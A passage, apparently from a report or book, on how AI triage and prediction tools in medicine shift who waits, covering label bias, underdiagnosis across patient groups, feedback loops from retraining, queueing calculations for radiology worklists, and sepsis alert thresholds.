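| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
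| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at identifying the outcome it was trained to predict, but the others did nearly as well. The share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first row to the last.

Doctors corrected little of the bias, even though the software gave them more information about each patient. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. If the programme had drawn patients at random within each band of scores, the share would have been 18.3%, and the difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance. If it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health within each band, 26.9% would have been Black.

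The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84% to 7,758. This test used existing data and didn't measure how many patients received a nurse as a result.

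A label based on illness also has weaknesses. A chronic condition appears in the record only if a clinician diagnosed it, so people who seldom see a doctor look healthier than they are. The label also measures need rather than benefit, and some very ill patients may gain little from an extra appointment.

### When software misses more disease in some groups

Researchers have since also found group differences in software that reads images, where the label is a disease. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on 707,626 chest X-rays from three public collections and counted how often the models labelled an ill patient's X-ray "no finding".

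In the one collection that recorded race and insurance, the model missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. It often missed disease at even higher rates in patients who belonged to two of these groups. The model also raised fewer false alarms in these groups, so it was labelling these patients healthy too often rather than making more errors of every kind.

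One reason for caution is that, in a collection from a research hospital that selects its patients, the model missed disease most often in men and in patients over 80, although there were very few images of the oldest group. The labels came from software that read radiologists' reports, so some apparent misses may be labelling errors. Another way of counting also gives the opposite result. Among patients the model called healthy, a smaller share of the young patients than of the older ones were ill, because fewer young patients are ill to begin with.

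Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) explain in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that if a disease is more common in one group, an imperfect model cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable predictions in the two groups. A hospital has to choose which to equalize. For a queue, equal sensitivity probably matters more, because sensitivity determines what share of the ill patients in each group move up.

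A newer kind of model has similar gaps. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, which learned from X-rays paired with written reports instead of disease labels. On a set of 666 X-rays, it matched or outperformed three board-certified radiologists at detecting several findings, but its rate of missed disease differed more between groups than theirs did. In a Spanish collection, the gap between women and men exceeded five percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. The widest gap was 24 points, for multiple nodules, but with only 102 such cases the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

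CheXzero's internal data also predicted a patient's race far better than the radiologists, who did little better than guessing. This may explain part of the gap, but it doesn't prove that the model uses race when it looks for disease. Both studies tested research models on stored images, so the gap may be different in a commercial triage device.

If the software has a lower sensitivity for one group of patients, those with the condition will be later in the queue on average. Suppose 40 X-rays are waiting, and the software flags five and moves them to the front. The flagged X-rays have an average place of 3 and the rest 23. If the software catches 90% of collapsed lungs in men, a man with a collapsed lung has an average place of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 23 = 5. If it catches 75% in women, a woman with the same condition has an average place of 8.

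Without the software, both groups would have an average place of 20.5. With it, both move up on average, but women move up less. Patients whom the software misses, more of whom are women, end up slightly further back than they would have been without it. How much longer they wait depends on how busy the list is.

A hospital could lower the cut-off for the group with more misses, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues see several problems with this. Cut-offs based on small groups are unreliable, and people describe their own race inconsistently. Each added characteristic also multiplies the number of cut-offs, so two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups would need 40. Either way, the hospital needs to count misses by group to know whether there is a gap.

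### How a ranking changes what the next model learns

Clinicians examine highly ranked patients sooner and more closely. This changes what happens to those patients, or how fully clinicians record it. A new model later trained on these records may learn the effects of the old ranking as if they were facts about the patients.

If radiologists look harder at the scans that software flags, a new model trained on their reports can repeat the software's misses. Suppose 100 patients have a thin bleed that is easy to overlook, and the software flags 60 of them. Radiologists examine the flagged scans more closely and find 59 of those 60 bleeds, but only 34 of the other 40. The archive then records seven bleeds as "no bleed", including six that the software also missed. A new model that learns from these reports will be more likely to treat similar scans as normal.

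Retraining a model can make the order swing back and forth when the patients ranked first are treated sooner. Suppose type A patients have a 30% risk of deteriorating if they wait and type B patients 20%, and prompt treatment lowers the risk to 10% for either type. The first model puts type A first, so only 10% of them deteriorate. A second model, trained only on the latest records, estimates the risk at 10% for type A and 20% for type B, so it puts type B first. Type A patients now wait, 30% of them deteriorate, and a third model puts them first again. Every other model has the wrong order, although each one correctly estimates the rates in its data.

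Feedback can also make a mistake persist. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The centre reserves the treatment for those with the longest expected survival, which it predicts from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, so they get the radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to it, so the centre treats the patients who would benefit less.

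A routine check could miss this, as an invented example shows. Suppose the centre has 50 patients with slow tumours and 50 with fast tumours, and used to treat them all with radiotherapy. After six months, 30 of the slow group and 20 of the fast group were alive. Radiotherapy had made no difference to the slow group but had doubled survival in the fast group. Under the new policy, 30 of the slow group and 10 of the fast group survive, so ten more people die.

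A common measure of a model's accuracy is the AUC, the chance that it scores a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5. In this example the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups. Anyone who monitored only the AUC would think the model had improved.

The reverse can happen when a model directs a useful treatment to high-risk patients. Fewer of them die, so their outcomes become more like those of low-risk patients and the AUC falls. A hospital may then switch off a model that was saving lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when each pattern occurs in a simplified case, where patients differ in one yes-or-no characteristic and the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. Their simulations also produced harmful models whose AUC rose, even when treatment effects were not extreme.

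Another check is calibration, which means that predicted risks match actual ones. The centre's model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast tumours, and only 20% now survive. This mismatch would show that something had changed, but a model that helped patients would also become miscalibrated. In the simplified case, a model that stays calibrated after a hospital starts acting on it has not changed outcomes.

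Retraining removes this warning. A new model would predict 20% survival for patients with fast tumours, which is correct under the current policy but looks like a stronger reason to withhold treatment. van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse a single deployment, but they cite two studies of repeated updates. Perdomo and colleagues examined when a model's predictive performance stabilises over successive versions, and Liley and colleagues also examined the effect on outcomes. Both questions matter because, in the radiotherapy example, the predictions would stabilise after one update while patients kept dying early.

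*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital might refuse ECMO to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%, and its prognostic model might put people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant in that group. Without ECMO, more of them may die. If ECMO later improves, nobody will learn whether it could save them, because none of them receive it.

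A prediction can also prevent learning when it does not change the outcome. Suppose doctors stop treating the man in the coma because a model predicts he will die, and he would have died even with treatment. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts this prediction as self-fulfilling too, because it changed how he died. His death appears to confirm the prediction, but the doctors cannot tell from it whether treatment would have saved him.

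*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes a partial remedy, which is to give less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This leaves the model with less to learn from, and it requires the hospital to have kept each patient's score, place in the queue and time of treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict what would happen under a particular treatment. Building these requires either large trials or records that capture the important reasons why doctors treated some patients and not others. For the woman on warfarin, such a model would estimate her risk if treatment starts now and if it starts in an hour, and the software could sort the queue by the difference.

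## How reordering a radiology worklist changes who waits

Reordering a worklist doesn't make radiologists read faster, so moving one scan forward delays others. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, predicts how much longer or shorter each group of patients will wait. A department can do the basic calculation by hand before installing a ranking tool.

### Reading in order of arrival

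In a first-in-first-out worklist, the radiologist always opens the case that has waited longest. Waiting time depends mainly on traffic intensity, the rate at which cases arrive divided by the rate at which the department can read them. A radiologist who takes 5 minutes per case can read 12 an hour. If 10 arrive each hour, the traffic intensity is 10/12, or 0.83, and the radiologist is reading 83% of the time.

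Cases still queue, because they sometimes arrive close together and some take much longer than 5 minutes. The standard model of one reader assumes that cases arrive at random and that reading times follow an exponential distribution, in which most readings are short and a few are very long. A new case waits for the rest of the reading in progress and for every case ahead of it. If S is the mean reading time, ρ the traffic intensity and W the mean wait, then:

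W = ρS + ρW, so W = ρS / (1 − ρ)

The term ρS is the average wait for the reading in progress to finish. The radiologist is busy with probability ρ, and if reading times are exponentially distributed, the current reading will take another S minutes on average, however long it has already lasted. The term ρW is the average time needed to read the cases already waiting, because their average number is the arrival rate times W and each takes S minutes on average. In this example W is 4.17 / 0.167, or 25 minutes. The radiologist opens 17% of cases as soon as they arrive, while 11% wait more than an hour.

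The mean wait rises steeply as the traffic intensity approaches 1. It is 2.5 minutes when 4 cases arrive an hour and 95 minutes when 11.4 arrive. The wait at 11.4 cases an hour is nearly four times the wait at 10, although only 14% more cases arrive.

### Moving flagged cases to the front

Now suppose the department adds an AI triage device that moves every flagged case ahead of every unflagged one. The radiologist finishes the current case before opening a flagged one (non-interrupting priority) and reads flagged cases in order of arrival. Of every 100 cases, 10 have the target condition. With a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, the device flags 9 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 without the condition. It therefore flags 18% of cases, and reading them takes 15% of the radiologist's time (0.18 × 0.83). This share is ρ₊, and the share for unflagged cases is ρ₋.

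A flagged case waits only for the reading in progress and the flagged cases ahead of it:

W₊ = ρS + ρ₊W₊, so W₊ = ρS / (1 − ρ₊) = 4.17 / 0.85 = 4.9 minutes

An unflagged case waits for the reading in progress, the flagged and unflagged cases already in the queue, and any flagged cases that arrive while it is waiting:

W₋ = ρS + ρ₊W₊ + ρ₋W₋ + ρ₊W₋

The first two terms add up to W₊ and the last two to ρW₋, so W₋ = W₊ / (1 − ρ), or 29.4 minutes.

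Patients with the condition wait 0.9 × 4.9 + 0.1 × 29.4 = 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 25 before. But none of them has a typical wait of 7.4 minutes. Nine in ten wait about 4.9 minutes, and the one whom the device misses waits 29.4, which is 4.4 minutes longer than without the device. The same formulas give these mean waits, in minutes, for quieter and busier lists:

| Cases per hour | Everyone, without AI | Flagged | Unflagged | All with the condition | Extra wait if missed |
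|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 25 | 4.9 | 29.4 | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| 11.4 | 95 | 5.7 | 114.6 | 16.6 | 19.6 |

On the quiet list, the device changes almost nothing. On the busiest list, patients with the condition wait over an hour less on average, but those the device misses wait about 20 minutes longer than before. The busiest list, in the bottom row, is the least realistic case because a queue that busy would take days to settle at its average, and no hospital's arrival rate stays constant that long.

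In the middle row, the mean wait over all patients stays at 25 minutes because each time a flagged case overtakes an unflagged one, the flagged case waits one reading time less and the unflagged case waits one more. Per 100 cases, the 18 flagged cases save 20.1 minutes each and the other 82 lose 4.4 minutes each, so the total saved and the total lost are both 362 minutes. Nine of the 18 flagged cases are false alarms, and they get half of the saved minutes.

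The mean wait stays the same only if flagged and unflagged cases take equally long to read on average, and if the radiologist's pace doesn't change. Suppose a 10-minute case and a 5-minute case are waiting. The mean wait for the pair is 2.5 minutes if the radiologist reads the short one first and 5 minutes if the long one goes first. A device that brings forward slow, complicated scans therefore raises the overall mean slightly. A flag may also change how long the radiologist spends on the scan, which these formulas leave out.

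The extra wait for a missed case equals W × ρ₊ / (1 − ρ₊), so it grows with every false alarm. If lowering the cut-off gives 97% sensitivity and 70% specificity, patients with the condition wait 6.9 minutes on average instead of 7.4. The device then misses 3 in 100 of them instead of 10, but each missed patient waits 11 minutes longer than without the device. Patients without the condition also wait longer than they did at the old cut-off.

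The Geneva software flagged 18% of scans, the same share as in this example. It caught only 58.5% of subdural bleeds that occurred alone. If it ordered this list, a patient with such a bleed would wait 15 minutes on average, and a patient with several types of bleeding would wait 5.5 minutes. Even with a subdural bleed, the woman on warfarin would probably gain from the device.

### Whether a flag interrupts the radiologist

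Under interrupting priority, when a flagged case arrives, the radiologist sets aside the unflagged case being read and returns to it later. In the 10-an-hour example, this cuts the average wait for flagged cases from 4.9 minutes to 0.9. Unflagged cases still wait 29.4 minutes to be opened, but interruptions add an average of 0.9 minutes before they are finished. In the model, the radiologist resumes exactly where the reading stopped. If in practice it takes a minute to find the place again, or if interruptions cause errors, the four minutes saved for flagged cases may not be worth it.

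Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews these devices, assumed this kind of priority in their first model, QuCAD. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* that many devices are designed for radiologists who read flagged cases immediately. QuCAD covers one device and one disease. It also includes emergency cases that are read before all others, such as those for which a physician requests an immediate reading.

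In the paper's main example, one radiologist takes 10 minutes per case at a traffic intensity of 0.8. The condition affects 10% of patients, and the device has 95% sensitivity and 88% specificity. Patients with the condition are seen 36 minutes sooner on average. (The paper's text also gives a reduction of "about an hour" for nearly the same setting, which can't be right because the mean wait without the device is only 40 minutes.) The same calculation implies that a patient whose condition the device misses waits almost 50 minutes, about 10 minutes longer than without the device.

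At a traffic intensity of 0.3, the device saved only a few minutes. Adding a second radiologist also reduced the saving. At an intensity of 0.8, the prevalence of the disease made little difference. Emergency cases also made little difference, even when they were half of all cases, probably because they delay everyone else about equally with and without the device. Lowering the device's cut-off increases the saving at first because the device catches more patients with the condition. Lowering it further shrinks the saving because false alarms fill the front of the queue, and if the device flags every case, the list returns to order of arrival.

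### Several devices on one list

A department with two or more devices has to decide how their flags rank against each other. It can put all flagged cases into one urgent class and read them in order of arrival, or it can rank the diseases, so that cases flagged for the most urgent disease are read first. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) extends QuCAD to cover both arrangements, with or without interruption, in new software called multi-QuCAD.

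For a hierarchy without interruption, the mean wait in class k is:

Wₖ = R / ((1 − σₖ₋₁)(1 − σₖ))

R is the average time left on the reading in progress, which is ρS in the earlier example. σₖ is the share of the radiologist's time taken up by class k and all the classes above it. With one flagged class and one unflagged, this gives the earlier 4.9 and 29.4 minutes. (Anyone who checks the paper's algebra should know that its separate formula for a single non-interrupting urgent class gives the interrupting answer of 0.9 minutes. The paper also calls a term in R a variance, but the formula needs the mean of the squared reading time, which is twice as large when reading times are exponential.)

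Mastrianni and colleagues applied the model to brain scans with three conditions. Large vessel occlusion, a clot in a major artery of the brain, appears on CT angiograms. Subdural bleeding and subarachnoid bleeding (into the space around the brain) appear on plain CT. For illustration, the researchers ranked occlusion as most urgent, then subarachnoid bleeding, then subdural. One device screens for occlusions and another for subdural bleeds, but none screens for subarachnoid bleeds.

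They took the accuracy of each device from the average of 12 products that the FDA had cleared: about 92% sensitivity and 91% specificity for occlusions, and 94% and 93% for bleeds. They couldn't find published figures for the mix of scans, so they assumed that 30% were angiograms. One radiologist takes 30 minutes per scan. The paper plots its results, but its inputs and the formula above give these mean waits in minutes at a traffic intensity of 0.8, without interruption:

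| Condition | No AI | Occlusion device only | Both devices, one urgent class | Both devices, hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large vessel occlusion | 120 | 32.8 | 38.4 | 34.5 |
| Subdural bleed | 120 | 125.7 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| Subarachnoid bleed | 120 | 125.7 | 139.5 | 139.6 |

Adding the second device shortens the wait for patients with a subdural bleed by almost an hour and a half and lengthens it for patients with an occlusion by less than six minutes. Patients with a subarachnoid bleed, which the researchers ranked as more urgent than a subdural, wait nearly 20 minutes longer than they would with no AI. A department that measured only the first two groups would miss this delay and consider the change a clear success. Switching to a hierarchy shortens the wait for patients with an occlusion by four minutes but doesn't help patients with a subarachnoid bleed, because their scans are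 still in the last class. Allowing interruption makes the savings and delays about a quarter larger at this traffic intensity.

The 20-minute delay is partly due to the 30-minute reading time. All waits in the model scale with reading time, so with 5-minute readings the delay would be a little over 3 minutes. Having only one radiologist also makes both savings and delays larger than in a bigger team. The researchers chose this setting to estimate the maximum effect.

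The choice of conditions is also artificial. The 12 bleed products look for bleeding inside the skull in general, but the researchers used their average accuracy for a hypothetical device that looks only for subdural bleeds. A real bleed detector would also flag many subarachnoid bleeds. The calculation better fits urgent conditions that none of a department's devices look for, such as a brain abscess in some departments.

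False alarms shorten the wait for some patients whose conditions a device doesn't target. As the researchers made the subdural device less specific, it wrongly flagged more scans with subarachnoid bleeding, until those patients waited less instead of more. The delay therefore depends on how often a device flags scans for the wrong reason, though this doesn't justify buying an inaccurate device. Mastrianni and colleagues had no hospital data to test the multi-device model against. Testing it would require knowing every condition on the list, including those that no device looks for, and when someone opened each case.

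### The longest waits and a limit on them

Average waiting times reveal little about the patients who wait longest. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) simulated waiting times in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, using data from a university hospital in Hamburg. They used the timestamps of 1,408 examinations to model how fast X-rays arrive and how fast radiologists report them, including night shifts, breaks and phone calls. Two radiologists ranked eight findings by urgency, with pneumothorax first, and an annotated sample of 600 X-rays showed how common each finding was. The simulation covered 11,000 simulated days and about a million X-rays.

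The clock ran from the creation of an X-ray to its final report. The table gives the average and the longest turnaround time in minutes:

| Order of the list | Pneumothorax, average | Pneumothorax, longest | Normal X-ray, average | Normal X-ray, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80.1 | 890 | 80.2 | 940 |
| AI with 5% false alarms | 35.6 | 1,178 | 113.9 | 2,093 |
| AI with 5% misses | 36.7 | 1,293 | 101.8 | 2,094 |
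| AI with 5% false alarms and a waiting limit | 38.5 | 979 | 114.4 | 1,412 |
| Perfect classifier | 30.3 | 320 | 131.5 | 2,087 |

False-alarm and miss rates apply to each finding separately. With 5% false alarms, the AI missed 18% of pneumothoraces but cut their average turnaround by more than half. A perfect classifier would cut the average by only another five minutes. But the longest turnaround rose by almost five hours because the AI sent some missed cases to the back of the list on busy days.

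Missing fewer cases didn't shorten the longest waits. When the researchers lowered the cut-off until the AI missed only 5% of each finding, the longest turnaround for pneumothorax rose further, to 1,293 minutes. About 38,000 of the million X-rays would show a pneumothorax, so the AI would still miss around 1,900 of them, and one miss on a day when waits are very long is enough to set the maximum. The lower cut-off also produced more false alarms, which are read before missed cases.

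A limit on the waiting time worked better. Once an X-ray has waited for a set time, the software gives it the highest priority, whatever the AI found. This cut the longest turnaround for pneumothorax to 979 minutes and added only three minutes to the average. Baltruschat and colleagues describe the result as a return to the current standard, which slightly overstates it, since the longest turnaround in order of arrival was 890 minutes. For congestion, the second most urgent finding, the longest turnaround was 1,357 minutes with the limit and 916 in order of arrival.

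The limit on waiting time can't be very short. If most X-rays reach it, most of the list has top priority and the radiologist is again reading roughly in order of arrival. In the one-reader example, unflagged cases wait 29 minutes on average, so a 15-minute limit would move a large share of them ahead of newly flagged cases. A limit of several hours would seldom apply on an ordinary day but would still prevent the longest waits.

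The maximum wait is also an awkward measure for a hospital to use, because it depends on a single case and tends to grow with the length of the measurement period. The share of patients who wait more than, say, four hours would be more stable. The researchers also warn that their AI was trained mainly on data from outpatients, while most of the hospital's patients were inpatients, so it would probably miss more cases in practice than in the simulation.

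### What happened to embolism scans in Chicago

The FDA researchers later compared QuCAD with hospital records. In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) studied 11,252 chest CT angiograms from an academic medical centre in Chicago, before and after it installed a device that flags pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. They measured turnaround time from the end of the scan to the first preliminary report, so it included the reading as well as the wait. The device reordered the worklist, and the paper does not describe it drafting reports.

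For scans that showed an embolism, mean turnaround in working hours fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes, a saving of 22.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 5.9 to 38.6). On nights, weekends and holidays it fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a difference of 2.8 minutes that could easily be due to chance. QuCAD predicted savings of 29.6 minutes in working hours and 2.1 minutes outside them.

The agreement is encouraging but depends on the assumption that three radiologists were available. The timestamps couldn't show the actual number, and the department said it usually had three or four. With four during working hours, QuCAD predicted a saving close to zero.

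One radiologist more or fewer greatly changes the time saved because it changes the traffic intensity. In working hours, a case arrived every 2.17 minutes and took about 6.2 minutes to read on average, so the traffic intensity was about 0.95 with three radiologists and 0.71 with four. Outside working hours, a case arrived every 3.19 minutes, so it was about 0.64 with three radiologists and 0.97 with two. The same device in the same hospital could therefore save half an hour or almost nothing, depending on how many radiologists are working.

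There are other reasons for caution. The researchers excluded almost a third of the original 16,579 scans because the recorded end of the scan came after the report, which happens when staff enter the time late. Late entries may also have shortened some of the turnaround times they kept. Judging by the dates, the period with AI began around the end of 2019, so most of it fell during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the number and mix of patients may have changed. The researchers give turnaround times only for scans with an embolism. If reports on scans without one also came faster, something besides the device probably contributed.

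The study also doesn't report what happened to patients the device missed or didn't target, although the effect on the rest of the list was probably small. The radiologists who read these angiograms also read many other kinds of scan, and only 0.3% of all their cases showed an embolism. At its stated accuracy, the device would flag about one case in 200, and everyone else would wait about 1% longer. Ten such devices, or one that flags a common finding, would probably have a larger effect.

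A hospital can estimate its own traffic intensity in a similar way. Thompson and colleagues had no record of when radiologists opened a case, so they used the time between closing one case and closing the next as the reading time. They did this only for residents, who usually read without a break, and ignored gaps of more than an hour. Senior radiologists have other duties between cases, so this method would overstate their reading times. A hospital can download the original QuCAD and multi-QuCAD for free and run them with its own figures.

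### Studies that found little or no saving

The Chicago researchers also summarise mixed results from embolism devices at other hospitals. Batra and colleagues found that reports arrived 12 minutes sooner, a statistically significant difference. Rothenberg and colleagues measured a fall from 52.1 to 44.0 minutes, and Schmuelling and colleagues found a mean reduction of 7 minutes, but neither change was statistically significant.

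The contrast is greater for incidental embolism, which appears on a scan that a doctor ordered for another reason. Topff and colleagues reported that the median turnaround fell from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148 minutes, while Savage and colleagues found no significant change.

Differences in traffic intensity probably explain part of this. A device can save days if routine scans wait for days, as they must have done at Topff's hospital, but it can't save much time if radiologists already open most scans within minutes. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology* (Cellina, Cè and colleagues, 2022) describes an early simulation by Annarumma and colleagues that also started from a long backlog. Reordering cut the delay for critical chest X-rays from 11.2 days to 2.7. Studies may also find no saving because they are too small to detect one, or because some radiologists don't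 follow the new order.

### Eight radiologists in Singapore

In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, a study from Changi General Hospital in Singapore, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) asked eight radiologists to report 1,054 chest X-rays twice. The radiologists first worked in order of arrival, without AI. After a four-week break, they reported the same X-rays in an order set by AI, with the most urgent category first. Mean turnaround fell 91%, from 876 to 82 minutes. For the 28 X-rays in the critical category, median turnaround fell from 563 to 19 minutes.

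The clock started when the radiologist began the reporting session. An X-ray's turnaround therefore depended on its place in the session and on what the radiologist did before reading it. It excluded any time the patient had waited before the session. The researchers caution against treating these figures as individual patients' waiting times.

In the second session, radiologists also had to use a tool that turned the AI's findings into a draft report, and the median time from opening an X-ray to finishing its report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. Because the worklist was reordered in the same session, the researchers couldn't separate the effects of the two changes.

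The results for normal X-rays show that reordering can't be the main cause. These X-rays go to the back of the list, so reordering alone should have delayed them, but their median turnaround fell from 672 to 64 minutes. Faster reporting would explain some of this drop, since each finished report shortens the wait for every X-ray behind it.

Faster reporting probably doesn't explain a drop this large. If the radiologists shared the X-rays equally, each had about 132. At 4 minutes per X-ray, which is slower than most of the readings in the first session, each radiologist would need about nine hours, and the average X-ray would be finished less than five hours after the start. The mean was 876 minutes, or more than 14 hours. The first session used live worklists during routine work, so breaks and other duties may have added many of those hours.

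Comparing categories within the second session shows the effect of reordering more clearly. In that session, the median turnaround was 19 minutes for critical X-rays and 64 for normal ones, while in the first session the categories didn't differ significantly. Reordering therefore seems to have put critical X-rays about 45 minutes ahead of normal ones, although 28 critical X-rays are too few for a precise estimate. All eight radiologists did the session without AI first, so they had already seen every X-ray when they read it with AI.

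AI doesn't reliably speed up reporting either. Sridharan and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Hwang and colleagues in which AI help with emergency department chest X-rays made no significant difference to efficiency. They also cite a study by Wenderott and colleagues in which AI made prostate MRI take longer.

### Whether patients do better

Neither the Chicago nor the Singapore study measured patient outcomes. The closest evidence is on length of stay. Cellina and colleagues report that Davis and colleagues found that turnaround fell from 67 to 59 minutes with AI prioritisation, and length of stay from 471 to 425 minutes. The faster reports are unlikely to account for all 46 minutes, although a report that arrives 8 minutes sooner could shorten a stay by more than that if, for example, it comes before a shift change. Other things at the hospital had probably changed too. Schmuelling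 and colleagues found no significant effect on how long patients spent in the emergency department.

Thompson and colleagues tried to estimate how saving time would affect stroke patients' outcomes. They took a published estimate that treating patients 15 minutes sooner leaves 3.9% of them with less disability, and assumed that the benefit grows in proportion to the time saved. Saving 40 minutes would then leave about 11% of patients with less disability. However, the published estimate is for the time to treatment, while QuCAD predicts the time until a radiologist opens the scan. If the stroke team looks at the images itself and starts treatment before the report, opening the scan 40 minutes sooner saves the patient no time. The patient may also gain nothing if the radiologist opens the scan sooner but can't reach the physician.

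## Setting the threshold and route for an alert

Unlike a reordered worklist, an alert interrupts a particular nurse or doctor, so each false alert takes time from other patients. Many hospitals use alerts to find patients who are getting worse, especially those with sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics and fluids can save these patients, but the first signs are often subtle.

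### From a blood pressure reading to a pop-up

*Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes an alert system that five Saudi hospitals tested in the SCREEN trial. Suppose the woman on warfarin is on one of their wards and develops a chest infection.

Nurses record a patient's blood pressure and breathing rate every four hours and her level of consciousness every 12. The software gives one point for a systolic blood pressure of 100 or below, one for 22 or more breaths a minute, and one for anything less than full alertness. Two points within 12 hours trigger an alert. A systolic blood pressure of 98 at 8 am and 22 breaths a minute at 6 pm will trigger it even if her blood pressure has recovered by then. If she becomes confused an hour after a nurse checked her alertness, the score may not change for another 11 hours.

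The alert then takes three routes. The bedside nurse gets a pop-up with a request to tell the doctor and record that this was done. The nurse in charge of the ward gets a sound and a message on a mobile device. The doctor gets a pop-up when opening the woman's record and must answer whether she seems to have sepsis. Answering "yes" silences the alert for 24 hours, and "no" silences it for 12. If the doctor chooses "remind me later" or "I am not from the primary team", the pop-up returns whenever a doctor opens the record.

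This design relies on the nurses to reach a doctor who doesn't open the record. Other systems could use a timer that sends an unanswered alert to someone else. In SCREEN, according to a summary by Critical Care Reviews, nurses acknowledged the alert for 73% of the patients who triggered one, and doctors for 72%. If unanswered alerts went to a second person with the same chance of responding, about 7% would remain unanswered. The real figure would probably be higher, because a ward too busy for one person to respond is often too busy for the next. The timer also adds delay, so if three people in turn each have 15 minutes to respond, a patient could wait 45 minutes before staff know that nobody has.

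### A threshold for 1,000 patients

Most newer systems produce a score from 0 to 100, and the hospital chooses the threshold. Take 1,000 patients, 50 of whom will deteriorate:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 97% |
| True alerts | 40 | 30 |
| False alerts | 95 | 29 |
| Missed patients | 10 | 20 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 30% | 51% |

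The lower threshold finds ten more patients and raises 66 more false alerts, or between six and seven for each extra patient found. That seems worthwhile if an assessment takes a few minutes and the missed patients might die. Some developers have accepted many more misses. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* cites a sepsis model by Giannini and colleagues with a specificity of 98% and a sensitivity of 26%. Among these 1,000 patients, it would raise only 19 false alerts but miss 37 of the 50 with sepsis.

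The choice also depends on how many alerts staff can answer. Suppose the 1,000 patients pass through the hospital in ten days, and one nurse has three hours a day for assessments that take 20 minutes each. The nurse can assess nine patients a day. The higher threshold produces about six alerts a day, so the nurse sees all of those patients, including the 30 who are deteriorating. The lower threshold produces 13 or 14 a day. If the nurse takes them in no particular order, a third go unassessed and the nurse sees only about 27 of the 40 deteriorating patients it flags, fewer than with the higher threshold. With four and a half hours a day, the nurse could answer every alert, and the lower threshold would be better.

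If the nurse instead sorts the alerts and always takes the highest score first, the 30 patients above the higher threshold still get a visit. There is also time for about 31 of the other 76 alerts, which would include about four more deteriorating patients, for a total of 34 in the same three hours. A hospital with few staff may therefore do better with a lower threshold and a sorted list than with a higher threshold, if the alerts can wait long enough to be sorted.

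These totals treat every true alert as useful, which it is only if nobody had already noticed that the patient was ill.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a US vendor of electronic records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model combined data from the record into a score from 0 to 100. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked it against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

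Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 (67%) of those with sepsis. Only 843 of the flagged stays, about 12%, involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and this was far below what Epic had reported. Doctors had promptly treated many of the patients the model flagged, so it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 flags.

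According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic disputed the conclusions, arguing that Michigan's low threshold would be expected to produce more false alarms. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the system with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. The low threshold explains the false alarms but not the missed cases, because the model missed 67% of cases at that threshold and would have missed more at a higher one. Michigan's threshold was also within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested.

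The disagreement was partly about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one researcher accepted Epic's analysis on its own terms but objected that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone. Those codes are a poor guide to when the illness began, which matters a great deal for a warning.

### Alerts that come after the doctor has acted

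An accurate model can still alert too late to be useful. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, a model that uses antibiotic orders as an input will raise the patient's score, and the resulting alert will flag a condition the doctor already suspects. Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotics as an input.

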